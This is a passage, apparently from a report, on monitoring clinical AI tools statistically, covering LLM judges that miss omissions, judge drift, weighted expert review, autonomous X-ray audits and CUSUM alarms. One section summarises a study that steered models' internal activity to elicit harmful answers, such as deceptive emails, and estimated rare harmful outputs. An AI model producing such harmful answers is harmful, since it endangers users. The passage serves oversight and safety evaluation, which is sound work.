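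where n is the number of outputs the checker examined. The hospital measures the false-alarm rate on m₀ outputs that experts found acceptable, and sensitivity on m₁ known severe errors.

Suppose the hospital had tested the checker on 1,000 acceptable outputs and 100 severe errors, then run it on 100,000 outputs. The estimate of 0.6% would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the true rate could be from zero to 1.9%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false-alarm rate. Testing the checker on 4,000 acceptable outputs would halve the margin, while running it on a million outputs would barely reduce it.

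No correction can help if the checker never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge flagged nothing in a batch of work by AI agents that handle transactions, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in the same batch. With a flag rate of zero, the correction formula gives an estimated error rate of zero or less.

The correction also assumes that the checker's sensitivity and false-alarm rate stay the same when the tool changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption with two models' answers to exam questions. For one checker, sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate was 0.38 on one model's biology answers but only 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models gave a confident but wrong estimate of which model was more accurate.

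The same thing could happen after an update to a clinical tool. Suppose the true severe-error rate rises from 1% to 1.3%, but the checker's sensitivity falls from 85% to 60% because the new model's errors are harder to recognise. If the false-alarm rate stays at 3%, the flag rate falls from 3.8% to 3.7%. A hospital that still used the old sensitivity would estimate that the severe-error rate had fallen to 0.9%.

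### Omission blindness

A checker's sensitivity can also vary greatly by kind of error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether judges could find facts missing from AI-written visit notes. They built pairs of notes that differed by one error. In 293 pairs the flawed note left out a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it added or altered something.

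They tried eight versions of a judge, which differed in whether the instructions mentioned missing information, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it ran once or eight times. For added or altered content, the judges ranked the flawed note below its correct partner 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was only 50% to 63%, where 50% is what guessing would achieve.

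Judges did no better when they had only one note, as they would in a hospital. Two versions flagged 40% to 42% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of correct notes. Of the versions that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of correct ones.

The researchers think omissions are hard to detect because they leave no text for the judge to point to. They got better results by first having a model list the facts in the consultation, then checking whether each fact was in the note. One version did this in separate steps and found 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Another did everything in a single prompt and found 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, but still missed almost two-thirds of the notes with omissions. Neither version worked when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

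Most of these results come from one family of models, which the researchers ran without extra reasoning. A judge from a second family flagged about 20% of the notes that had omissions, with a false-alarm rate below 4%, so some judges may miss fewer omissions than others. Fox and colleagues use LLM judges in their company's evaluation service. They chose the thresholds for their two better methods after seeing the results.

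An automated judge that misses most omissions can hide a large increase in severe errors. Suppose a judge catches 85% of severe errors of commission and 10% of severe omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. At first, each kind of error occurs in 0.5% of notes. Then the vendor shortens the notes, so severe errors of commission fall to 0.4% and severe omissions rise to 1.6%. The total severe-error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, but the judge flags 3.4% of notes before and after the change.

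### Errors that checkers share

Adding more checkers helps less if they make the same mistakes. At Stanford, the brain-bleed software missed about 40% of bleeds. If each of the five submodels had also missed 40%, independently of the software and of each other, all five would have missed only about 1% of the bleeds that the software missed. The actual figure was 22%. Many of the bleeds that all five missed were probably hard for any model to detect. Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence.

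LLM judges also overlap in the errors they catch. Ghafouri found that the best single judge scored 0.81 and all six combined scored only 0.85. Adding the rules helped more, because the rules caught skipped checks and false claims that some judges missed, while the judges caught wrong codes.

The judge and the tool may share the most errors when they come from the same model family. Li, Akhtar and colleagues point out that if both models lack the information that a treatment is dangerous, the tool may recommend it and the judge may approve it. Comparing the judge with other models from that family would not reveal the problem. Of the 49 studies they reviewed, 27 used only GPT models as judges, and 13 involved no human experts.

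### Changes in the judge itself

A hospital's flag rate can change because the judge has changed, even if the tool is the same. The company that supplies the judge may replace the underlying model, or hospital staff may edit the scoring guide. None of the 49 studies tested whether a judge's scores stayed stable over time.

Very small changes in a judge's false-alarm rate can matter, as they do with human reviewers. If a judge with 85% sensitivity had its false-alarm rate rise from 3% to 3.1%, the share of outputs it flags would increase by slightly more than if the severe-error rate had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%.

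The hospital can separate the two causes by regularly running the judge on a fixed set of outputs that experts have already reviewed. Suppose the judge flagged 60 of 2,000 acceptable outputs in January. In February, it flags 25 that it had passed and passes 5 that it had flagged, for a total of 80. The tool can't have caused the increase, because the outputs are the same. If the judge were only varying at random between runs, a split as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about 3 times in 10,000.

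Judges vary between runs. In Ghafouri's study, repeated judgements of the same record agreed 93.4% of the time. The hospital should therefore run the judge more than once on the fixed set at the start to see how much its verdicts normally vary. If the supplier allows it, the hospital should also keep using one exact version of the judge and run any replacement alongside it for a while before switching.

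### Setting thresholds by risk control

If a checker gives scores, the hospital has to decide which scores count as flags. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called risk control to set the threshold so that one type of mistake stays below a chosen limit.

To limit false alarms, the hospital collects n outputs that experts have found acceptable. It then chooses the threshold that flags the most outputs while still satisfying

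[n/(n + 1)] × (share wrongly flagged) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest false-alarm rate it will accept. With 999 acceptable outputs and a limit of 3%, the threshold can wrongly flag at most 29 of them. The guarantee is that the false-alarm rate will be no more than 3% on average, if the hospital were to repeat the whole process with many different samples. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit for a chosen share of samples, such as 95%, but usually needs more labelled outputs and produces fewer flags.

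The hospital can limit missed errors instead, using the same calculation on a collection of severe errors. With 99 severe errors and a limit of 10%, the threshold can miss at most 9 of them. But if severe errors occur in 1 of every 1,000 outputs, experts would have to read about 99,000 random outputs to find 99. Injected errors are easier to obtain, but the guarantee applies only if the errors in the collection resemble those the tool will make in use. The guarantee can also fail after drift.

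Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems and harmful conversations, not clinical outputs. The thresholds mostly kept mistakes within the chosen limits. But when the researchers limited missed errors, false alarms were common, especially for the model that made fewer mistakes. Risk control can't make a poor checker better at telling errors from acceptable outputs. If a checker gives notes with omissions about the same scores as complete ones, any threshold will either miss most omissions or flag many good notes.

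### Validating a checker

A hospital should test a checker on outputs from its own tool, giving the checker the same patient data it will receive in use. Fox and colleagues found that thresholds chosen on their constructed notes did not carry over to 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. Testing a threshold on the same outputs used to set it can also be misleading. In one of their experiments, software rewrote a judge's instructions to improve its performance. The revised judge flagged 2 of 22 correct notes used during development (9%) but 22% of correct notes it had not been tried on.

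To measure the false-alarm rate, experts should review a random sample of outputs and run the checker on those they find acceptable. The sample should not exclude outputs that another checker has flagged, because that would make the false-alarm rate look too low. The often-suggested sample of about 200 is too small for this purpose, because at a false-alarm rate of 3% the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points.

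Random samples will rarely contain enough severe errors to measure a checker's sensitivity. The hospital can add errors confirmed in past reviews and incidents, and inject others into real outputs. It should report results for these groups separately, because injected errors may be easier to spot and past errors may include many that an earlier checker found. It should also report sensitivity separately for each important kind of error, such as omissions and wrong doses. If a checker catches 59 out of 59 errors of one kind, the hospital can be 95% confident that the checker would miss fewer than about 5% of similar errors.

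There is little evidence about how often to repeat these tests. A reasonable minimum is to repeat them before any planned change to the tool, the checker, their instructions or the patient data they receive, and as soon as possible after any unannounced change. Between changes, the hospital could test the checker on its fixed set every month and on newly reviewed outputs every quarter. The new outputs are needed because the fixed set can reveal a change in the checker, but not whether the tool has started making errors the checker doesn't recognise.

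## Choosing which outputs experts review

A checker narrows the search for severe errors, but experts still must choose which outputs to read. Suppose a tool produces 100,000 outputs a month, of which 100 contain severe errors. The hospital's checker has the accuracy assumed in the previous section, a sensitivity of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. It flags 3,082 outputs, 85 with severe errors and 2,997 without. The other 15 severe errors are among the 96,918 unflagged outputs. Experts can review 1,000 outputs a month, which is about one full-time job at ten minutes each.

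### Random review and flagged review

If the experts draw their 1,000 outputs at random from the whole month, they will find one severe error on average, and none in 37% of months. Each output they read represents 100 outputs from the month, so finding one severe error gives an estimate of 100 for the month, and finding two gives 200. The estimate is very rough, but a fault in the checker can't distort it.

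Experts find many more errors when they read flagged outputs. If they read 1,000 of the 3,082 flagged outputs, they will find about 28 severe errors. Reading every flagged output would find all 85 severe errors among them, but it would take three people instead of one. Even then, nobody would read the outputs containing the 15 errors that the checker missed, so the hospital couldn't tell whether it had missed 15 or 1,500.

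*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* shows how many flags experts may have to review to find each error. Software compared 25,104 chest X-rays with the radiologists' written reports and flagged 5,289. An outside radiologist reviewed every flag and sent 47 to the hospitals' own radiologists, who confirmed a clinically relevant missed finding in 35, or one for every 151 flags. The 35 are a minimum, because the radiologists did not re-read the X-rays that the software did not flag.

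### Weighting an uneven sample

The experts could instead read 500 flagged outputs and 500 unflagged ones, with each group drawn at random. On average they would find about 14 severe errors, nearly all among the flagged outputs. That is a rate of 1.4%, far above the true rate of 0.1%, because flagged outputs make up a much larger share of the sample than of the month's outputs.

Weighting corrects this by counting each reviewed output as the number of outputs it stands for:

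weight = 1 / (chance that the output was selected).

A flagged output has a 500 in 3,082 chance of selection, so it counts as 6.164 outputs. An unflagged output has a 500 in 96,918 chance, so it counts as about 194. If the experts find 14 severe errors among the flagged outputs they review and none among the others, the estimate for the month is 14 × 6.164, or about 86 severe errors.

This estimate is unbiased, which means that over many repeated samples it would average the true number, 100. It can still be wrong in almost every individual month. In about 93% of months, the experts will find no severe errors among the 500 unflagged outputs, and the estimate will be around 85. In most of the remaining months they will find one, which adds 194 and brings the estimate to about 280.

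A month with no errors found among the unflagged outputs is therefore not very reassuring. By the rule of three, 500 clean reviews are consistent with an error rate of up to 0.6%, or roughly 580 missed errors a month. If the experts found no errors in a year of reviewing unflagged outputs, the limit would fall to about 48 a month, but only if the tool and the checker had stayed the same all year.

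Large weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. If an expert wrongly marks one unflagged output as a severe error, the monthly estimate rises by 194, so a second expert's check matters most for unflagged outputs.

### Finding errors and estimating their rate

The sample that finds the most errors gives a poor estimate of how many there are. The table compares four ways to use the 1,000 reviews. The last column gives the standard deviation of the monthly estimate, which is roughly how far the estimate typically falls from the true total of 100 errors.

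| Outputs reviewed | Severe errors found, on average | Typical error in the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from the whole month | 1 | 99 |
| 1,000 flagged | 28 | No estimate possible |
| 500 flagged, 500 unflagged | 14 | 58 |
| 300 flagged, 700 unflagged | 8 | 53 |

Splitting the reviews equally between flagged and unflagged outputs gives about as precise an estimate as 2,900 purely random reviews would. The most precise split is close to 300 flagged and 700 unflagged, because most of the uncertainty comes from the huge unflagged group. But moving 200 reviews to that group would miss six severe errors that the equal split finds, and each might have helped the hospital fix a fault.

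*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found the same conflict in models that work on computer code. Methods designed to find failures did so early, while statistical sampling across a wide range of cases gave the most reliable accuracy estimates. A larger testing budget did not change this result.

A hospital that has just installed an update may care most about finding errors quickly, so it could review mostly flagged outputs for a few weeks. It should still review some unflagged outputs and record each output's chance of selection, because the weights can't be calculated later without it.

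### More groups and risk scores

A hospital could group outputs by type of case, drug, ward or the number of checkers that objected, instead of by whether they were flagged. In SaFE-Scale, 15 of the 200 questions produced almost half of the high-risk errors, so a hospital that knew which types of case produced such errors could review more of those cases.

*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) describes a detailed sampling design for administrative texts. Three LLMs judged whether each text concerned research, and the researchers sorted the texts into six groups by the models' votes. Within each group, texts involving more money had a higher chance of human review, and people read all of the 71 largest research grants and commitments. A hospital could likewise have experts read all of its most dangerous outputs, such as flagged orders for anticoagulants. Each of these would have a weight of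 1 because it is certain to be selected. The paper's design also gave 391 texts no chance of selection. Weighting can't correct for outputs that are never eligible for review, so a hospital shouldn't exclude night shifts or short notes just because they are inconvenient to review.

If the checker gives scores, the hospital can use importance sampling instead of groups, making higher-scoring outputs more likely to be picked. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) compared this method with other designs by simulating reviews of six classification models. The largest dataset had 342,035 cases, and the model was wrong in 0.44% of them. The table shows how many randomly chosen reviews each review was equivalent to in simulations with a budget of 500 reviews.

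| How the reviews were chosen | Random reviews that each one was worth |
|---|---|
| At random within groups | 2.6 |
| By risk score | 4.2 |
| By risk score within groups | 6.3 |

Choosing outputs by risk score can also be less informative than choosing them at random. On a small breast cancer dataset, each review chosen by score was only as informative as 0.92 randomly chosen ones, because the scores predicted errors poorly. Combining the scores with groups raised this to 1.65. If a score gives a severe error a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, that error counts as 10,000 errors if selected, which makes the estimate too unreliable to use. A hospital can avoid this by setting a minimum chance of selection for every output.

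Marsigli and Lopez de Haro made each group's sample proportional to the group's size. They argue that the ideal split is usually impractical to calculate because it requires knowing how errors vary within each group, and learning that would take many reviews. In the 100,000-output example, proportional samples would include 31 flagged outputs and 969 unflagged ones, which is hardly better than a random draw. Proportional sizes are a safe choice when a hospital knows little about its groups, but a tested checker gives it enough information to do better.

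The gains are smaller when errors are not rare. In one example from *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), an LLM predicted people's ratings well in one group of outputs and badly in another. Reviewing the two groups at different rates reduced the number of human reviews by at most 12.9%.

### Triggers

Experts can also choose cases by looking for triggers in the record after the tool produced its output. A trigger is an event that suggests something went wrong, such as a clinician overriding the tool, an unplanned return to hospital, or a dose of a drug that reverses another drug. Hospitals used triggers to find harm from ordinary care long before they had AI tools. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review which concluded that voluntary incident reports find about 4% as many harmful events as trigger-based review.

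Some triggers indicate harm much more reliably than others. In *Detection of adverse events in older adults undergoing surgery*, a fall in haemoglobin of more than a quarter pointed to harm from care 95% of the time. The figure was 81% for a blood transfusion and 42% for admission to intensive care. Ten triggers never occurred, including use of flumazenil, which reverses some sedatives. Results also differ between hospitals and patients. *Validation of triggers and development of a pediatric trigger tool* reports that 22.8% of triggers at one children's hospital pointed to harm, compared with a range of 3.75% to 44% for other children's tools.

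These percentages are for harm from any cause. A patient's haemoglobin might fall because an AI summary left out an anticoagulant, but surgery is a more common cause. The share of triggers caused by an AI error is therefore likely to be much lower, and someone has to read the chart to identify them. Full chart reviews in the surgical study usually took 60 to 90 minutes. At that rate, experts could review only about 110 to 170 charts in the time it takes to read 1,000 outputs at ten minutes each.

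Triggers can uncover errors that the checker missed, including omissions, because they don't depend on the text of the output. But they can't measure the rate of severe errors, since many severe errors set off no trigger. Override counts are especially misleading. In the earlier example of tenfold overdoses, overrides fell from seven in January to two in March only because prescribers missed more of the bad doses, and a hospital that counted overrides would have mistaken the drop for a large improvement.

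A hospital can learn what its triggers miss by reviewing the same random sample of charts with a second method. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* compared two teams' reviews of the same 350 orthopaedic admissions, one using a trigger tool and the other a different method of record review. The teams found 160 harmful events between them, and physicians then re-examined those that only one method had found. A hospital can also treat cases with a trigger as one more group, review a random share of them and a random share of the rest, and weight the results.

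### Tools that work without a clinician

When software reports a scan or renews a prescription by itself, there are no clinician overrides for experts to review. Radiology departments often check quality by looking for discrepancies between two readings of the same image, but *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that such audits are impossible if no radiologist reads the image. Incident reports are a poor substitute, because staff rarely report problems with medical devices. The article proposes that radiologists re-read a random selection of the "normal" X-rays, which would allow the two readings to be compared again. This remains a proposal in the UK, where the law requires a human to sign off every report.

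A trial in five National Health Service hospitals suggests how many X-rays experts would have to re-read to find one miss. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes running commercial software silently on 63,083 X-rays over a year, while radiologists reported them as usual. The software called 12,422 of them normal. Experts examined the cases in which the software and the report disagreed and found 31 clinically significant misses. The published miss rate of 0.05% is a share of all the X-rays. Among those the software called normal, which no radiologist would see if the software were used for triage, the rate is 0.25%, or about 1 in 400.

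Suppose the software had issued those 12,422 reports alone and radiologists had re-read a random 5% of the X-rays, or 621. They would have expected to find one or two of the 31 misses, with a 20% chance of finding none. If they found none, there could still have been nearly 60 misses that year. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the miss rate within a year, they would have to re-read about 4,000 X-rays, almost a third of those the software was meant to spare them from reading. Hospitals using the same software could share this work by pooling their results.

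The choice of denominator matters in other studies too. In the Danish study *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, the software detected 99.1% of abnormal X-rays. The published counts also imply that it would have called only 130 of the 1,529 X-rays normal, and that 10 of those 130 were abnormal. Only one of the 10 had a critical finding.

The radiologists who re-read the images will also make mistakes. In the Danish study, the original radiology reports identified 93.5% of the X-rays with critical findings, compared with 99.8% for the software. A radiologist who knows that the software has called an image normal may also look less carefully. Mixing the audit images into the ordinary worklist without labelling them would help prevent this. It would also mean that radiologists keep seeing normal X-rays. The UK article warns that radiologists who see only abnormal ones may lose their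 sense of what normal looks like.

The sampling rate could also vary with a patient's symptoms and history. The UK article gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. Radiologists could re-read a larger share of X-rays from patients like this and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

Breast screening in Europe may soon need similar audits. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes software that can now report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. Vara's monitoring system tracks changes in equipment, the cancer detection rate, and the share of women called back for more tests. A fall in the detection rate could mean that the software is missing cancers or that fewer of the women screened have cancer. Re-reading some of the cleared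 mammograms would help show which.

While physicians decide every case in Utah's prescription pilot, the state can examine each disagreement between them and the software. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to fully automate refills soon. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the software refers complex cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. Those cases resemble flagged outputs, so the random sample that eventually replaces full review should come from the remaining renewals.

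### Rare answers to the same input

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it can answer the same input differently each time. The log contains only the answer it gave that time. Suppose a tool omits apixaban from 1 of every 200 summaries of one patient's chart. The logged summary will almost certainly include the drug, and a reviewer will pass it. A tester would have to run the tool on the same chart about 600 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the omission.

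A random audit of logged outputs stays unbiased even if the model's answers to the same chart vary between runs, because it samples the answers that patients' care depended on. The variation matters more when a hospital tests a new version on a fixed set of charts and runs each chart once. A dangerous answer that appears once in 200 runs would probably not show up in the test, but would appear regularly if the hospital treated thousands of similar patients.

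Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that answers a request safely once may answer it harmfully on another try. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a deceptive email to get someone's bank details. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five on both measures, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These were not clinical questions, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a medical tool would make a severe error.

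Running every input 10,000 times is too expensive for routine use. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, the same idea as picking suspicious outputs more often and then weighting them. They altered each model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, and collected answers from the altered version. An LLM judge decided which were harmful. The researchers then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one:

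estimated probability = (1/k) × sum of [p(x) / q(x)] over the harmful answers,

where k is the number of answers collected, p(x) is the chance that the original model writes answer x, and q(x) is the chance that the altered model does.

For example, suppose the altered model gives a dangerous answer in 50 of 500 runs, and it was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write each of those answers. Each one counts as a thousandth of an answer, so the estimated rate for the original model is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 runs of the original model would have a 95% chance of producing no dangerous answers. In the researchers' tests, the method matched brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers.

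The method needs access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because researchers have to alter the model's internal workings. A hospital that rents a closed model can't do this, although the model's developer could. The estimate also depends on the judge, and this dependence could be a serious problem for omissions. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and models that don't reason at length before answering, so an agent that takes several steps would need a more complicated version.

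Small changes in a request's wording can affect a model's answer as much as chance does. When another model generated non-adversarial rewordings of the requests, one rewording raised the tested model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%. If clinical tools are similarly sensitive, testers should vary how a chart is written as well as run it many times.

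## Tracking the severe-error rate and setting alarms

Suppose a tool makes a severe error in 1 of every 1,000 outputs, and experts review 1,000 randomly chosen outputs every month. They will find one severe error a month on average. The hospital wants to know as soon as possible if that average rises to two, without investigating every month that has more errors just by chance.

### Why monthly percentages mislead

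If the tool stays the same, about 37% of months will have no severe errors, another 37% will have one, and 26% will have two or more. The monthly rate will therefore jump between 0%, 0.1% and 0.2%, and anyone who compares consecutive months will often conclude that the rate has doubled or that the problem has gone away. A real doubling would be hard to see, because 41% of months would still have no more than one severe error.

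Hospitals already use control charts to track infections and surgical complications. These charts graph a measure over time, with limits that mark its normal range. Benneyan (2001), in *Design, Use, and Performance of Statistical Control Charts for Clinical Process Improvement*, gives rules for how much data each point needs and notes that better processes take more data to monitor. At a severe-error rate of 1 in 1,000, his rules require about 3,000 to 5,000 outputs per point, or three to five months of reviews. He also recommends at least 25 points before deciding that a process is stable, which would take more than six years.

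The hospital could instead test each month's count separately and raise an alarm at four or more severe errors. A tool that hasn't changed reaches four in only 1.9% of months. But over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 21%, and over five years it is 68%. The test is also weak, because a tool whose rate had doubled would reach four in only 14% of months. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) explains that repeating a test designed for a single sample will eventually give a false alarm even if the model never changes.

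### Counting outputs between severe errors

A g-chart plots the number of outputs between consecutive severe errors, so it gains a point whenever reviewers find an error, not at the end of each month. Benneyan considers them particularly useful for rates below 1%.

If the severe-error rate is p, the chance that the next severe error comes within g outputs is

1 − (1 − p)^g.

The hospital chooses how often it will accept a false alarm, α, and solves for the gap that is suspiciously short:

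g = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − p).

With p at 0.001 and α at 5%, g is 51, so two severe errors within 51 outputs of each other raise an alarm. The more familiar limit, three standard deviations below the average gap, doesn't work here because it would be negative. The average gap is 1,000 outputs, and the standard deviation is almost the same.

A single gap between severe errors is weak evidence that the error rate has changed. A 5% limit gives a false alarm about every 20 severe errors, or every 20 months. A 1% limit reduces false alarms to one every 100 months, but the hospital would take about 25 months to detect a doubling of the rate. It can detect a doubling much sooner by counting how many outputs it takes to accumulate five severe errors, then restarting the count. If it raises an alarm when five occur within 1,970 outputs, false alarms still come about every 100 months, and the average time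 to detect a doubling falls to about seven months.

Unusually long gaps between severe errors also matter, because the tool may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped recognising its errors. *Does a Starting Positive End-Expiratory Pressure of 8 cmH2O Decrease the Probability*, a study of complications in patients on ventilators, treated a gap as unusually long if 99.865% of gaps would be shorter. For a severe-error rate of 1 in 1,000, that means about 6,600 outputs without a severe error.

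### Adding up the excess with a CUSUM

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, combines evidence from several months. Each month, the hospital adds the number of severe errors to a running sum and subtracts a reference value, k. If the sum falls below zero, the hospital sets it back to zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k),

where x_t is the month's count. An alarm sounds when S reaches a chosen level, h.

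The reference value lies between the normal average, λ₀, and the average the hospital wants to detect, λ₁. For counts of rare events, the best choice is

k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀).

If severe errors normally average one a month and the target is to detect a rise to two, k is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. The table covers eight months, with an alarm level of 4.

| Month | Severe errors | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
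| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.24 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.80 |
| 8 | 3 | 4.36 |

The alarm sounds in month eight, although no month had more than three severe errors. Testing each month separately, with a threshold of four, would have missed the increase.

Farran criticises monitoring methods that confuse the month of the alarm with the month when the rate changed. On a CUSUM, the last time the sum was at zero gives a rough estimate of when the change happened. Here that was month two, so the hospital should look first for something that changed around month three, such as a model update.

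The CUSUM responds faster to larger increases. Six severe errors in one month would set off the alarm immediately, even if the sum had been at zero. But if the average rose from 1 to 1.3 errors a month, the sum would still tend to fall, and any alarm would be mostly luck. A hospital that wants to detect increases that small needs a lower reference value and many more reviews.

### Choosing the alarm level

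A low alarm level detects a real increase sooner but causes more false alarms. To choose a level, the hospital can simulate thousands of artificial histories, some with an average of one severe error a month and some with two, and record how long each takes to reach the alarm. For this example, the averages are:

| Alarm level | Time to a false alarm if nothing changes | Time to detect a doubling |
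|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52 months | 5.6 months |
| 4 | 116 months | 7.4 months |
| 5 | 247 months | 9.2 months |

Raising the CUSUM's alarm level from 3 to 5 makes false alarms almost five times rarer and delays detection by less than four months. At level 3, the CUSUM gives false alarms about as often as the monthly threshold of four severe errors, but it detects a doubling of the severe-error rate in 5.6 months instead of 7. These times are averages, so some alarms will come much sooner or later. At level 4, the chance of a false alarm in any one year is still roughly 10%.

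Adjusting the alarm level cannot make up for too few reviews. At level 4, the hospital reviews about 7,400 outputs between the doubling and the alarm, not far below the fixed sample of about 9,100 calculated earlier.

Organ transplant programmes have used CUSUMs for years, with different alarm levels. Snyder, Salkowski and Wey (2019), in *Developing CUSUM Charts for Monitoring Transplant Outcomes*, argue that the level should depend on what happens after an alarm. False alarms should be very rare if an alarm might lead a regulator to close the programme, but staff can tolerate more of them to find problems earlier if an alarm only starts an internal review. A proposed French system accepted a false-positive rate of 10% to 40%, while the US system aimed for 5%. SRTR, the US transplant registry, set its levels by simulating 500 charts.

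After an alarm, the hospital also has to decide where to restart the sum. Restarting at zero assumes someone has already fixed the problem. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary of CUSUM Monitoring of Outcomes Following Liver Transplantation* (2016) explains that declines in transplant outcomes rarely have a single cause and that changes take time to work, so the UK charts restart partway to the alarm level. In the example above, the hospital might restart at 2, so that a second alarm would come sooner if the errors continued.

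These charts have not overwhelmed staff with alarms. *Summary of CUSUM Monitoring of Outcomes Following Liver Transplantation* (Wallis and Taylor, 2025) lists one alarm in 48 monthly reports, and it did not require a formal response. This low count doesn't show how many real declines the charts missed. The alarm came in October for transplants performed up to the end of May, a delay due partly to the charts counting deaths within 90 days. A hospital monitoring an AI tool would have a similar delay if its reviewers fell months behind.

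### Charts for an uneven sample

The calculations so far assume that experts review a random sample, but the better plan in the previous section was to review 500 flagged and 500 unflagged outputs each month. The hospital can't simply add the errors found in the two groups, because they have very different weights. If it changed the split between the groups, the raw total would change too.

Flagged and unflagged outputs can be charted separately. Reviewers would find about 14 severe errors a month among the flagged outputs. If the tool's severe-error rate doubled and the checker still caught the same share, they would find about 27, which a CUSUM chart would usually detect within a month or two. This is much faster than relying on a random sample, but it works only for errors that the checker recognises. If the extra errors were omissions that the checker missed, the count would stay near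 14. The chart of unflagged outputs could eventually reveal them, but slowly, because reviewers normally find an error there only about once a year.

### A test that can be checked at any time

A sequential likelihood-ratio test updates the evidence after every output. It compares how probable the results would be at the higher rate, p₁, with how probable they would be at the normal rate, p₀. The evidence starts at 1. Each severe error multiplies it by p₁/p₀, and each clean output multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀). After n outputs with s severe errors,

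E = (p₁/p₀)^s × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^(n − s).

The evidence that the severe-error rate has risen from 1 to 2 in 1,000 doubles with each severe error and shrinks by about 0.1% with each clean output. The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 20. After 3,000 outputs, the evidence would be about 13 with eight severe errors and about 26 with nine, so nine are needed to trigger the alarm.

If the true rate is still 1 in 1,000, this test has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever raising an alarm, however often the hospital checks it. This is for the same reason that a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. At the normal rate, each output is a fair bet because it has a 0.1% chance of doubling the evidence and a 99.9% chance of shrinking it slightly, which leaves the evidence unchanged on average. Statisticians call tests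 with this guarantee "anytime-valid".

If the rate is 2 in 1,000 from the start, the evidence takes an average of just over 8,000 outputs to reach 20. The test is much slower if the tool works well at first. After two years at the normal rate, with 1,000 reviews a month, the evidence would typically have fallen from 1 to less than 0.001. If the rate then doubled, the evidence would take about 19 months just to return to 1.

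*Severe head injury in children*, a study of deaths in intensive care, used a similar test for a doubling in the odds of death. It avoided this build-up of credit by resetting the evidence to its starting value whenever it fell below that value, which turns the test into a CUSUM. In the earlier example, each point on the CUSUM represents one doubling of the evidence, so an alarm level of 4 means that the results since the last reset favour the higher rate by 16 to 1. Resetting removes the guarantee of at most a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm, but it lets the hospital detect late changes much faster. This is usually a good trade for a tool in use for years. The version without resets is better suited to a limited period, such as the first few months after an update.

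Both methods depend on knowing the normal rate. If the hospital sets p₀ at 1 in 1,000 but the true rate has always been 1.3 in 1,000, the sequential test has a nearly 40% chance of eventually raising an alarm. Such a mistake is easy to make. Finding 10 severe errors in 10,000 reviews, for example, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

### Statistical tests with few expert labels

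Only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with tests that have known error rates.

They divide monitoring into two steps. The first tests whether the data have changed since before deployment. If so, the second tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance, τ, that the hospital chose in advance. For severe errors, the hospital would be testing whether

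current rate − earlier rate > τ.

The tolerance τ matters because, with enough data, even a harmless difference becomes statistically significant. If a hospital would act only on an increase of at least 1 in 1,000, it can set τ to 1 in 1,000 instead of testing for any increase.

The main obstacle is the shortage of expert labels. Dolin and colleagues suggest active labelling, in which software chooses the most informative cases for experts to review. Some of these methods favour cases where models are uncertain, so they could miss dangerously overconfident errors like those in SaFE-Scale. The hospital would still need experts to review a random sample.

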